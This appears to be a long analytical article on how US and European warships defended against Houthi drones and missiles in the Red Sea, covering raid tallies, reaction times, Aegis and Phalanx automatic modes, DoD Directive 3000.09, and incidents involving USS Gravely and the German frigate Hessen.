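Clutter can appear as a false streak, which sailors call a leader. One that seems to approach at 780 knots would cross 25 km in about a minute. The simplest way to tell it from a missile is to wait and see whether it vanishes, but waiting leaves the crew less time to fire if it is real. The captain described crews looking at such streaks and thinking, "well, I hope that's clutter."

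Tuning the radar to local conditions reduces the clutter, but the settings can go out of date as the ship moves or the weather changes. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports Cooper as saying that before the Houthis attacked USS Stockdale in November 2024, its crew used data from a naval center in San Diego to adjust the radar and their tactics at least three times in six to nine hours. He did not say what they changed. This was a good use of quiet hours, but it also made the crew more dependent on equipment and connections that can fail. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the Naval War College, warned in the same article that a good captain needs to know what to do when the technology breaks down.

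Even a crew that identifies a threat correctly can mistake two weapons flying close together for one. In June 2025, outside the Houthi campaign, the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner was helping to defend Israel when its crew hit an attack drone with a missile less than a mile from the ship. A second drone had been flying close behind it and was already too near for the ship's missiles, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026). The combat management system assigned the 5-inch gun, which hit the second drone a few hundred feet away with its third shot.

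### The largest raids

Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles on 19 October 2023. This is still the largest fight that officials have credited to one ship alone. According to the U.S. Navy, it began at around 4 p.m. and lasted 10 hours.

The Pentagon first reported three missiles and "several" drones. *Navy destroyer shot down missiles, drones over nine hours* (Slayton, 2023) gave the higher count two days later, but dated the fight to 18 October. Even the Navy's own account mentions an "initial combat engagement" on 17 October. If the Navy's main version is right, the fight lasted from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. Washington time, so the Pentagon may have given its first count while the crew were still firing.

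The second ten-hour raid began at around 6:30 a.m. on 26 December, according to *Massive One-Day Barrage of Houthi Attacks on Shipping Fended Off* (2023). The official announcement it quotes credited the destroyer USS Laboon and fighters from the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower with shooting down 12 one-way attack drones, three anti-ship ballistic missiles and two land-attack cruise missiles, but did not say who had shot down what. Navy Times noted that Central Command also did not say whether the Houthis were aiming at Laboon.

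There were more defenders on 9 January 2024. US Central Command, or CENTCOM (2024), reported a "complex attack" at about 9:15 p.m. towards shipping lanes in use by dozens of merchant ships. Carrier fighters, three American destroyers and the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and one ballistic missile. Grant Shapps, the British defense secretary, called it the largest Houthi attack in the Red Sea up to then, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Navies thwart largest Houthi Red Sea attack*.

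On 11 November 2024, the Houthis attacked USS Stockdale and USS Spruance as the ships passed through the Bab el-Mandeb. Major General Pat Ryder, the Pentagon press secretary, said the Houthis used at least eight drones, five anti-ship ballistic missiles and three anti-ship cruise missiles, according to *2 Navy Destroyers Attacked by Barrage of Houthi Drones, Missiles* (2024). A day later, CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Strikes Houthi Facilities and Weapons Systems* (2024) reported four cruise missiles rather than three, and said Air Force and Navy aircraft had helped defeat the attack.

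| Ships | Date | Duration | Drones | Cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney | 19 October 2023 | about 10 hours | 15 | 4 | none reported |
| Laboon, with carrier fighters | 26 December 2023 | 10 hours | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Gravely, Laboon, Mason and HMS Diamond, with carrier fighters | 9 January 2024 | not given | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Stockdale and Spruance, with aircraft | 11 November 2024 | not given | at least 8 | 3 or 4 | 5 |

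Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, the head of the Navy's surface forces, later said that Spruance's crew had shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones in one fight. He did not give the date, but his counts are no higher than the totals for the November raid. If he meant that raid, Spruance shot down most of the missiles and drones fired at the two destroyers.

Official tallies mostly list what the defenders destroyed, so they can undercount Houthi launches. Between 3 and 8 p.m. on 23 December 2023, Laboon's crew shot down four drones heading for their ship. The Houthis also fired two ballistic missiles into the shipping lanes that day, and no ship reported a hit, according to Naval News' *Houthis fire more Ballistic Missiles and Drones in the Red Sea* (2023). A count of shoot-downs would not include those missiles.

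Some other raids were nearly as large. Carney's crew shot down 14 drones on 16 December 2023, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. On 9 March 2024, US and allied ships and aircraft shot down 15 in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, according to the first official count reported in Seapower.

Many attacks were smaller. CENTCOM (2024) reported that Stockdale and the destroyer USS O'Kane faced three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile while escorting three merchant ships through the Gulf of Aden on 30 November and 1 December 2024. The Houthis attacked the same two destroyers again nine days later.

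The Navy credits Carney with 51 combat engagements, which its top officer, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, said took place over six months. That is about two a week, but nobody has said what counts as an engagement. If it means one weapon, the raids of 19 October and 16 December account for 33 of them, leaving only 18 for the rest of the six months. If it means one attack, which could involve several weapons, the crew fought 51 times and faced far more than 51 weapons.

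Cooper's totals for the whole fleet have the same problem. In January 2025 he counted 170 Houthi attacks on US warships and 140 on merchant ships over 15 months. That is about one attack every day and a half, though an attack could mean one drone or twenty. The balance between warships and merchant ships had also changed since February 2024, when Cooper told *60 Minutes* that only a small percentage of the weapons were aimed directly at US Navy ships.

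### What the averages hide

Carney faced 19 targets in ten hours, an average of one every 32 minutes. Attacks do not come at even intervals, so the average doesn't show how many targets the crew had to handle in the busiest few minutes. If the targets had been evenly spaced, a crew could have kept up indefinitely, with time between them to check, discuss and rest.

Some bunching would happen by chance, even without coordination. If the 19 weapons arrived at random moments in the ten hours, the probability that no two came within *d* minutes of each other would be (1 − 18*d*/600)¹⁹. The chance that at least one pair arrived within 90 seconds, the warning time of the sea-skimming missile, would therefore be 58 percent. For five minutes, it would be about 95 percent.

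The Houthis could also time their launches so that different weapons arrived together. If a ship is 100 km from the launch site, a drone at 50 meters a second takes about 33 minutes to reach it. The cruise missile in the earlier example takes 6 minutes, and a ballistic missile at the speed Cooper gave takes about 75 seconds. Launched in that order at the right intervals, all three can arrive in the same minute. An official report might then describe half an hour of attacks, even though the crew had almost nothing to shoot at until the end.

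Carney's crew could therefore have reached the same total by facing drones one at a time, or four or five together with hours of quiet in between. They had to stay alert even in the quiet hours, because nobody in the room knew when they would end. Robertson said that some days brought no activity and others were like 19 October, with "no real certainty".

The Navy should know which it was. Its ships record what their sensors and weapons do, and McLane said that analysts took about 40 days to process the data from the first Red Sea engagement but now take about 48 hours. He said that people misremember fights and that the Navy can reconstruct them from the recordings. The Navy has not published the arrival times for any of the four raids, and without them nobody outside the Navy can work out how many weapons a crew faced at once.

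### Missiles and shells

McLane also gave the best public count of what the ships fired. In the 15 months to January 2025, the surface fleet used 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles, 160 five-inch shells, and a combined 20 Evolved Sea Sparrow and SM-3 missiles (Ziezulewicz, 2025, *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*). The SM-2 is the standard long-range weapon against aircraft and cruise missiles, and the Sea Sparrow has a shorter range. The SM-6 can also stop a ballistic missile in the last part of its flight, while the SM-3 intercepts ballistic missiles midway. Ziezulewicz thinks the SM-3s were probably fired to defend Israel against Iran in April 2024, so the total probably includes some missiles that weren't used against the Houthis.

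That makes 220 missiles and 160 shells, or 380 rounds. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) gives the same numbers but also gives 380 as the number of separate engagements. Someone probably counted each round as an engagement, since the two totals are unlikely to match exactly by chance. This is another reason to be careful with Carney's 51.

McLane said the ships were using "about two rounds per incoming missile". At that rate, 220 missiles would have been enough for about 110 targets. The Navy says its ships, aircraft and submarines engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles in the period, so guns, jamming and aircraft probably dealt with most of them. Two weeks later, Cooper gave a higher figure of 480 drones shot down by US forces, which does not include missiles.

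The ratio does not show whether crews launched two missiles together or fired one, watched for the result, and fired again if it missed. Launching two together saves time but wastes a missile if the first would have hit. If two weapons of the kind in the worked example arrived together, a crew that had already spent a minute on identification would not have time to wait for the first result before firing again.

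Crews probably fired missiles fastest at the start. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reported that the fleet had fired about 100 Standard missiles (the family that includes the SM-2, SM-3 and SM-6) by February 2024. By January 2025 the total was between 200 and 220, so the fleet fired roughly half of them in the first four months and the rest in the next eleven.

As part of the change, the crew began using the 5-inch gun for some engagements. Robertson said the crew had realized they did not have "an endless pew-pew-pew magazine", and that the targets were "predictable enough" for the gun. An inexpensive shell suits a slow drone on a steady course, though the gun's short range leaves less time to fire again after a miss.

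Ammunition was more of a problem over months than on any one night. Carney can carry as many as 90 anti-aircraft missiles, according to Task & Purpose. Firing two at each of its 19 targets on 19 October would have taken 38. Firing two in each of the 51 engagements, if each involved a single incoming weapon, would take 102, which is more than a full load, so a crew could need to reload before the deployment ended.

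### Did any raid saturate a ship?

A raid saturates a ship when it presents more simultaneous threats than the ship's sensors, weapons or crew can handle in the time available. No publicly reported raid clearly saturated a US ship. Officials reported no damage to any warship in the four largest raids, and in three of them other ships or aircraft helped with the defense.

An undamaged ship does not prove that its defense worked, because the crew may have failed to stop a weapon that then missed, fell short or turned out to be heading somewhere else. A close call also does not prove saturation, since a lone missile can get through the outer defenses if it is detected late or an interceptor malfunctions.

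The raid of 9 January 2024 had the most weapons, but 18 of the 21 were drones, which are slow, and the defenders had four warships and a carrier's fighters. An even split among the ships alone would have given each about five targets, though the actual split is unknown. Crews sharing targets also have to avoid firing at the same drone, or leaving one alone because each crew expects another to shoot it.

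The best candidate is the attack on Stockdale and Spruance. It had fewer weapons, but about half were missiles, and it took place in and around a strait only 20 miles wide. The five ballistic missiles matter most. If they had arrived together and one officer had approved each shot separately, at nine to 20 seconds apiece, the decisions alone would have taken 45 to 100 seconds. The interceptors also had to fly out within Smith's warning time of one to two minutes. At 20 seconds per decision, the last one would probably have come too late.

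If two ships divided the five missiles, the crew that took three would have needed between 27 and 60 seconds for them. That is possible, but it leaves little time for the cruise missiles and drones. No official has said that the five arrived together, and the same crews could have managed comfortably if the missiles came several minutes apart. If they did arrive together, one order covering all five, or a rule approved beforehand, would have saved most of that time.

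## Which steps were automatic, and who set them?

Aegis lets a crew approve a rule like that hours before a raid. The time this saves depends on what the crew has set Aegis to do when a track fits the rule. It can alert them, prepare a shot and wait for approval, or launch a missile.

In any setting, the ship's systems do most of the tracking at the start of an engagement and most of the missile guidance at the end. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets. For the steps in between, crews can choose whether a person or a computer identifies the track, picks a weapon and permits the shot.

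### From manual to automatic

The Navy's manuals describe what a ship's combat system can do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a military specification for the contents of these manuals, uses the same three terms. Their meanings are fairly settled, although the detailed procedures for Aegis are secret.

In manual mode, a watchstander selects a track, an officer picks a weapon and approves the shot, and a watchstander at a console fires. Computers still calculate where the missile has to go.

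In semiautomatic mode, the system can also rank the tracks by how dangerous they look, match each one with a weapon and prepare the shot, but the ship doesn't fire until a person approves. This saves the officer the time it takes to set up each shot, but five missiles still need five approvals unless one order covers them all.

In automatic mode, the system launches against any track that meets the conditions the crew have set, unless someone stops it. If the officer is distracted for ten seconds, a ship in automatic mode still fires on time, even if the target is wrong, whereas a ship in semiautomatic mode fires late.

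Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons* that automatic modes exist because an attack on a ship can be too fast and too large for people to take in and respond to. He said at least 30 countries have weapons with some such mode, though people still make the firing decision in most cases. He was talking about these weapons in general, so his remarks are not evidence of what crews did in the Red Sea.

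### How a doctrine statement works

Crews can use doctrine statements to automate the response to one kind of track and handle everything else themselves, so they do not have to put the whole ship into one mode. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes people inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats.

The statements control three of the computer programs inside Aegis, one each for the radar, command and decision, and the weapons. A crew could therefore automate an early step and keep a later one manual. For example, they might let a rule automatically label certain tracks as hostile but still require an officer to approve every shot.

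The real statements are secret, so this one is invented:

*If a track is faster than 400 knots, lower than 1,000 feet, on a bearing between 040 and 130 degrees from the ship, and within 15 nautical miles, and if it has given no friendly IFF reply, engage it.*

The bearings cover a wide arc to the east, which is where Yemen lies for a ship in the southern Red Sea. A track has to meet all five conditions. Suppose the radar is following three objects, all of them hypothetical:

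| Condition | Cruise missile | Attack drone | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than 400 knots | 540 knots: yes | 110 knots: no | 420 knots: yes |
| Lower than 1,000 feet | 16 feet: yes | 2,000 feet: no | 800 feet: yes |
| Bearing 040 to 130 degrees | 085: yes | 070: yes | 110: yes |
| Within 15 nautical miles | 13.5: yes | 12: yes | 9: yes |
| No friendly IFF reply | yes | yes | yes |
| Result | engage | no action | engage |

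The column headings give away what each object is. Aegis has only the numbers below them.

The rule works well against the sea-skimming cruise missile from the earlier calculations, which comes over the horizon about 25 km (13.5 nautical miles) away. The missile meets every condition as soon as the radar has a firm track. If the crew took 20 seconds to decide, an interceptor would reach it about 15 km from the ship. If Aegis launched at once, the interceptor would reach it about 19 km out, leaving more time for a second shot.

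The drone does not meet the rule's speed and height criteria, so the rule has no effect on it. The crew still have to identify the drone and decide what to do. The lack of an alert does not mean the drone is harmless, because the rule tests only for objects that move like a low-flying missile.

They could widen the rule to catch the drone by lowering the minimum speed to 100 knots and raising the maximum height to 3,000 feet. But the rule would then also catch helicopters and light aircraft, including any whose transponders had failed.

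The danger is that a friendly jet could meet all five conditions. It would do so if its pilot had chased a drone down to 800 feet and the ship had registered no IFF reply, perhaps because of a software fault of the kind that figures in the USS Gettysburg case. In automatic mode, the ship would then launch, and a missile averaging 900 meters a second would cover nine nautical miles in less than 20 seconds. Somebody would have to notice the mistake and stop the engagement in that time.

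In semiautomatic mode, the officer would see the same wrong match but could ask the watchstander who talks to aircraft whether any jets were down there. If the statement only raised an alert, the crew would have even more time to check. The five conditions contain the same error in every mode, but the mode determines how many people have a chance to catch it.

The last condition in the statement is the weakest because it treats a missing reply, which shows that identification has failed, as a reason to shoot. The crew could add conditions to protect the jet, but each would also exclude some missiles. If they required the track to be heading for the ship, the rule would not cover a missile heading for the merchant ship beside it. Exempting the route that returning jets normally take would also exempt a missile that happened to fly along it.

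The crew's own officers make at least some of these choices. Under the same specification, one volume of a ship's manual should help the ship's combat system personnel develop its doctrine, with an emphasis on what the system can and cannot do. But no public document shows which doctrine statements any ship in the Red Sea had loaded, or who approved them.

### Phalanx in automatic and manual

Phalanx is simpler because it is a single gun with a short range. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, describes it as "essentially a stand-alone weapons system" that a crew can operate in automatic or manual mode against air targets. It has one control panel beside the gun and another elsewhere in the ship.

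In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun searches the air close to the ship with its own radar. If it finds a target that meets its criteria, it tracks the target, aims and fires. A person authorizes this beforehand by switching the gun to automatic. Even in manual mode, the radar and computer find the target and aim the gun, but a person has to give the command to fire.

Approving automatic fire is less risky for Phalanx than for missiles, because the gun can reach only a small area around the ship. Few friendly aircraft have reason to fly fast towards a destroyer at a range of one mile, although the ship's own helicopters must come that close when they land.

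The Phalanx gun has its own radar, so it can still find a missile if Aegis loses the track or never forms one. But a gun operating on its own may not benefit from all the work the crew have done to identify tracks in Aegis.

### What US policy allows

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect in January 2023, nine months before the first Red Sea engagement. It does not require a person to approve each shot, but designers must let the people who use a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary doesn't define "appropriate". Scharre (2023) noted that the department had kept this wording from the previous version, and called it a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

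The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input once someone has activated it. An autonomous weapon is also "operator-supervised" if operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

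A specific group means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and the definition expressly excludes a general class of targets. An officer who approves the invented doctrine statement has approved a class, namely fast, low objects from the east that have not answered. If Aegis then launches by itself, it seems to be acting as an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though one person wrote the rule and another approved it. If an officer has to approve each launch, the same system is a semi-autonomous weapon.

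The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three to approve it before it enters service. One exemption closely fits Aegis and Phalanx, though it names neither. It covers operator-supervised weapons used for local defense of a crewed platform, such as a ship, to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must select "materiel targets", a term that plainly includes drones and missiles.

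A small attack can qualify for the exemption. A single cruise missile that appears 90 seconds away would presumably count as time-critical, though the directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation". The exemption also covers "networked" defense, so the weapon does not have to be aboard the ship it protects.

An exempt weapon does not need the senior review, but the rest of the directive still applies. The services must test it realistically. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and they must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The system must keep its engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, or stop and prompt for more input.

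All this concerns what the Navy may build and put on a ship. The exemption allowed the Navy to send destroyers to the Red Sea with automatic modes, but it does not show when a captain could switch them on. Secret rules of engagement and each ship's own orders would govern that.

The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, warning that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

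The deadline fell at the start of September, but no revised text appears to have been published by December 2026. The 2023 version therefore seems to be the latest public one, and it was in force during the Houthi campaign of 2023 to 2025.

CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. CSIS is concerned with newer AI systems, but this broader definition also fits Aegis in automatic mode fairly well. The ship's computers select targets under rules the crew have loaded, and the missile only flies where the ship's systems guide it.

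### The missile that reached USS Gravely

The best-documented use of a weapon with an automatic mode came on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely's crew relied on Phalanx. At about 11:30 p.m. Yemen time, the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer shot it down. CENTCOM (2024) announced the shootdown and reported no injuries or damage, but did not name the weapon.

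The other details come from unnamed officials. Four of them told CNN, for *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, that the missile had come within a mile of the ship, closer than any earlier Houthi attack on a US warship. Destroyers in the area had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, and none had needed the Phalanx gun. A senior defense official then confirmed to Navy Times that the missile had come within a nautical mile and that the crew had used the gun.

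At 280 meters a second, a missile covers a nautical mile in 6.6 seconds. In *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, Lendon cites Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, who estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was about four seconds from the ship when the gun destroyed it. At that speed, a missile covers an ordinary mile in six seconds, and Schuster thought that Phalanx had fired for two or three seconds. If the gun started firing when the missile was about one mile away, the missile could have been about four seconds away when it broke up.

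A burst of that length uses 150 to 225 rounds at the gun's top rate of 4,500 a minute. Destroying a missile so close still leaves some danger, because large pieces can fly on for up to 500 meters. Schuster estimated that about 2 percent of the debris from a missile of this kind might reach the ship. For a supersonic or ballistic missile, the share could be as high as 70 percent. Phalanx might not be able to engage a ballistic missile falling from above.

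These times all assume that the missile was heading for Gravely. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) points out that Central Command did not say whether the ship was the target. If the missile was going to pass by, it was not six seconds from impact when it was a mile away.

Officials have not explained why none of the ship's longer-range weapons stopped the missile. The official who spoke to Navy Times declined to comment on that, but rejected any suggestion that the Houthis' attacks had become more sophisticated. Another official refused to discuss the shot at all, citing operational security, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

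Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, suggested several possibilities to Navy Times. The incoming missile may have flown so low that the radar detected it only when it was well inside the range of the ship's main missiles. The crew may have fired the 5-inch gun and missed. They may also have fired Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles and missed, though nobody outside the Navy knew whether the ship carried any. The War Zone wrote that the ship had probably used decoys or jamming as well.

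Low flight alone doesn't explain how the missile got so close. Under normal conditions, the sea-skimmer in the earlier calculations would take more than 80 seconds to fly from the horizon to one nautical mile from the ship, and about 40 seconds to get there from eight miles out, where other crews had been stopping such missiles. So something else probably went wrong. The radar may have detected the missile unusually late, the crew may have taken too long to identify it and fire, or they may have fired in time and missed.

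An automatic missile launch would have helped only if the delay came from the crew's decision. If the radar found the missile late, Aegis would have had no earlier track to act on in any mode. If the ship fired interceptors and they missed, launching automatically would not have helped. The case therefore cannot show that keeping a person in the decision nearly led to the loss of a ship, or that it made no difference.

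It is just as uncertain whether Phalanx was in automatic or manual mode. The crew may have fired it manually, even though the last six seconds are shorter than the nine that destroyer captains gave as their fastest decision. They might have been tracking the missile for a minute by then, and an officer could already have ordered manual fire as soon as it came within reach, with a watchstander waiting at the panel. In either mode, a person would have made the important decision before the last few seconds.

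### Which modes did the crews use?

None of these accounts of the Gravely engagement gives the gun's mode. In interviews about their engagements, none of the officers, including the captains of USS Carney and USS Mason, mentioned Aegis launching a missile without a person approving that shot. The ships could fire missiles automatically, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a crew used this capability in the Red Sea.

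The captains' accounts fit manual or semiautomatic fire better than automatic fire. Commander Jeremy Robertson of Carney listed three checks that come before firing, and Commander Justin Smith of Mason spoke of choosing what to do. A captain probably would not describe a choice if Aegis had already fired. But Robertson's "pre-planned responses" could have included doctrine statements, and a statement that raised alerts or prepared shots would also fit his account.

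The officers' silence about automatic launches is weak evidence against them, because the Navy was saying very little about its weapons. By The War Zone's count, Central Command had announced by the end of January 2024 that destroyers and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 missiles. But officials had confirmed using only one type of ship-launched missile, the SM-2. Officials who wouldn't name a weapon probably wouldn't have said whether it was fired automatically.

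The one public sign of automation at a later step comes from USS Thomas Hudner's fight off Israel in June 2025. The combat system assigned the 5-inch gun to the second drone, so a computer apparently chose the weapon. The published account does not establish whether a person then approved the shot.

### Changing the settings between raids

The captains were more open about how they adjusted their systems after a fight. Mason spent 215 days within reach of Houthi weapons. During the deployment, its crew sent about five terabytes of operational data to the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, the Navy's tactics center for surface ships, according to USNI News (2024). In return, the center told the crew how the ship's combat systems and people had performed and where they were vulnerable.

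The Navy had to speed this process up for it to be useful during a deployment. Captain Joseph Baggett, who runs the Navy's surface warfare schools, said that getting data from a ship to the center for feedback might once have taken 55 days and could now take 72 hours. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane later described a similar improvement.

Some help came faster. Robertson said Carney's crew had sent data ashore "on the fly" so that specialists could check how Aegis was performing and how the crew had configured it. In *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Fabey identifies these specialists as tactics instructors from the development center and analysts from the Navy's Corona Division, which independently assesses how Navy systems perform. The crew used their feedback to adjust Aegis to the conditions. Robertson said its performance could change even between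 morning and evening.

A radar setting that filtered out clutter well in the morning could be wrong by dusk, which helps explain why USS Stockdale's crew kept adjusting their radar before the attack of November 2024.

Crews also passed their settings on to each other. In Bahrain, Mason's crew invited sailors from the destroyer USS John S. McCain into its combat information center, replayed its engagements and showed them how it had set up the system. The visitors then ran similar scenarios on their own ship. When Mason left for home, Smith sent his combat systems officer to the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt to help train its crew before it went to the region. In the United States, Baggett's students practiced on a simulated Red Sea, with clutter that ships had recorded there and drones and missiles that moved like the Houthis'.

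There is less evidence of software changes. USNI News reports that quicker feedback lets crews make repairs, updates and adjustments sooner, but neither it nor Fabey names a particular software fix that followed a Red Sea engagement. Most public examples involve tuning the radar, which a crew can do in hours. New software would normally take longer because someone has to write and test it. Under Directive 3000.09, the services are also supposed to identify when a change to a weapon system or the conditions around it requires more testing.

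Analysts who advise crews on radar settings and doctrine statements exercise a form of human control over firing, although they don't approve shots. Radar settings affect which objects appear as tracks, and doctrine statements affect how Aegis labels those tracks and what it does with them. A change to either can affect every later engagement, including those in which an officer approves each missile by hand.

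In some respects, the analysts have better control than an officer has during a raid. An officer may have 15 seconds to decide, while the analysts have hours or days to replay the fight and often know how it ended. They can also compare one ship's engagements with another's and notice a fault that would look like bad luck to a single crew.

But the analysts were working from the last raid. Attacks came almost daily at times, so a crew could have to fight again on the old settings within the 72 hours. The Houthis could also change how they attacked, so a rule based on last week's missiles might not work against the next raid.

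The settings also interact, sometimes in ways a crew might not foresee. Suppose the invented doctrine statement is running in automatic mode when a false streak of clutter appears in the east, apparently approaching at 780 knots. It meets the speed and bearing conditions, and it will never answer IFF. If Aegis also assigns it a low altitude, it meets every condition once it seems to be within 15 nautical miles, and the ship fires at a target that doesn't exist. Heavier filtering would prevent that. But if the filtering also removes the faint return of a real sea-skimming missile, there is no track for the doctrine statement to match or for the officer to act on.

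Good preparation can't correct a particular mistake once a raid has started. If two tracks swap labels, the missile will go to the wrong aircraft even if the radar is perfectly tuned and the doctrine statement is well written. Specialists ashore can do little in an engagement that lasts 90 seconds, even with a live connection. The crew can still refuse a shot, switch off a doctrine statement or take Phalanx out of automatic, but someone in the room first has to notice that the track is wrong.

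## How did the European frigates and destroyers manage?

European crews faced the same decisions as American crews, generally with fewer missiles on board and on shorter deployments. French, British, German and Danish crews all shot down Houthi weapons in the first months of the campaign. Two of these crews also had serious failures. In February 2024 the crew of the German frigate Hessen fired at an American drone, and in March a fault stopped the crew of the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt from launching missiles during an attack. Each country's parliament took up the failure, so officials had to explain it in some detail.

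### Several missions in one sea

The European ships reported to different headquarters. Iver Huitfeldt and the British destroyer HMS Diamond supported the American-led Operation Prosperity Guardian, while Hessen belonged to the EU's Operation Aspides, whose mandate covers the defense of other vessels. At the beginning of March 2024, France, Spain and Italy were still directing their ships from their own capitals, according to *"Hesse" on fire*, an article in the German naval magazine marineforum. The Italian ship Caio Duilio had just arrived under national control. Italy had offered it as the flagship for Aspides, but the Italian parliament had not yet considered the mandate.

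A captain's permission to fire therefore came from one of several chains of command. These separate chains also affected identification, because a crew can rule out a friendly aircraft only if someone tells them where it is. American aircraft were flying over the same water as Hessen, but The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* points out that the ship was outside Prosperity Guardian's command and communications structure.

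### The French and British ships

On the evening of 11 December 2023, an air attack from Yemen set the Norwegian-flagged tanker Strinda on fire. The French frigate Languedoc, patrolling in the area, destroyed a drone that was directly threatening the tanker, according to the French defense ministry's statement *Interception par la Frégate multi-missions (FREMM) Languedoc en mer Rouge* (2023). Languedoc then stayed close to Strinda, which the ministry said prevented an attempt to divert the tanker. Nobody was hurt, and the destroyer USS Mason later escorted the tanker to the Gulf of Aden.

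According to the ministry, the French crew fired to protect a foreign merchant ship. A US captain would have needed authorization from Washington to do that unless his own ship was in danger. Early American statements, unlike the ministry's, often presented such shots as self-defense by a warship that happened to be nearby.

The hardest French engagement came on the morning of 21 March 2024, when the frigate Alsace was escorting merchant ships in the southern Red Sea. Militarnyi's *French Alsace frigate intercepts three ballistic missiles in the Red Sea*, citing the French armed forces, reports that the crew shot down three anti-ship ballistic missiles with Aster 30 missiles. It is unclear whether the three ballistic missiles arrived together or minutes apart, and therefore how quickly the crew had to decide.

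After Alsace's 71-day mission, its commander, Captain Jérôme Henry, told Le Figaro that "we weren't necessarily expecting this level of threat", according to The War Zone's *French frigate captain describes frenetic Red Sea combat*. He described drones flying low over the water and a "surprisingly high level of uninhibited violence". Captain Pascal Forissier of the frigate Provence later said that French sailors had faced almost every threat at sea, including armed surface drones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Au cœur de l'action en mer Rouge*.

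Alsace belongs to the air-defense version of its class, but it has only 32 launch cells for Aster missiles, according to Naval News' *French Navy Air Defense FREMM ‘Alsace’ Enters the Red Sea*. That is little more than a third of USS Carney's maximum load. Alsace's crew could not have fired two missiles at each of the 19 targets Carney faced on 19 October 2023. They would have had to use guns or jamming against some of the drones, or fire single missiles and risk a miss.

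HMS Diamond's crew helped defeat the raid of 9 January 2024. They shot down multiple drones during the deployment and then went to Gibraltar to rearm, according to The War Zone's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*. According to marineforum, the stop was for repairs, and the crew may have done both. Either way, the ship had to sail to the far end of the Mediterranean, so each round trip kept it out of the Red Sea for a long time.

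### Hessen fires at an American drone

Hessen began its mission on 23 February 2024, the day the German parliament approved it. A few days later, the crew detected an unidentified drone on radar. It was an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large, remotely piloted surveillance aircraft.

The defense ministry dated the incident to Monday 26 February, but a parliamentary briefing that marineforum quotes gives 24 February. The sources agree much better about what the crew did:

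1. They looked for an IFF reply and found none. The drone's transponder was off, according to marineforum.
2. They tried to call the aircraft and got no answer.
3. They contacted allied ships and aircraft in the area. No one identified the drone as friendly.
4. They fired two SM-2 missiles under their rules of engagement, and both missed.

The third step is the least clear. According to the briefing, Hessen "informed" its partners about the drone. marineforum describes a query to both coalitions that produced no result. The Maritime Executive reports that Michael Stempfle, the defense ministry's spokesman, said communication with the other operators "didn't work". These accounts could describe three different failures. The allies may have simply noted a report, not known the answer to a question, or never received the message.

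marineforum suggests two reasons why nobody claimed the drone. The American headquarters may not have had a clear picture of its own aircraft, or the drone may have been flying for another agency that did not want to share its position. The magazine adds that in some operations US ships don't share their Link 16 picture with allies outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Germany is not a member. This is informed speculation, and neither government has confirmed it.

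If it is right, the allies' silence was weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile than the crew may have assumed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 slow aircraft with no IFF reply are hostile and 20 are friendly. If allies can identify 19 of the 20 friendly aircraft, one remains among 81 unexplained contacts, and a crew that fires at one of those contacts has about a 1 percent chance of targeting a friend. If allies can or will identify only half of the friendly aircraft, ten remain among 90, and the chance rises to 11 percent. In both cases the crew would have seen the same thing, an unknown aircraft that nobody had claimed.

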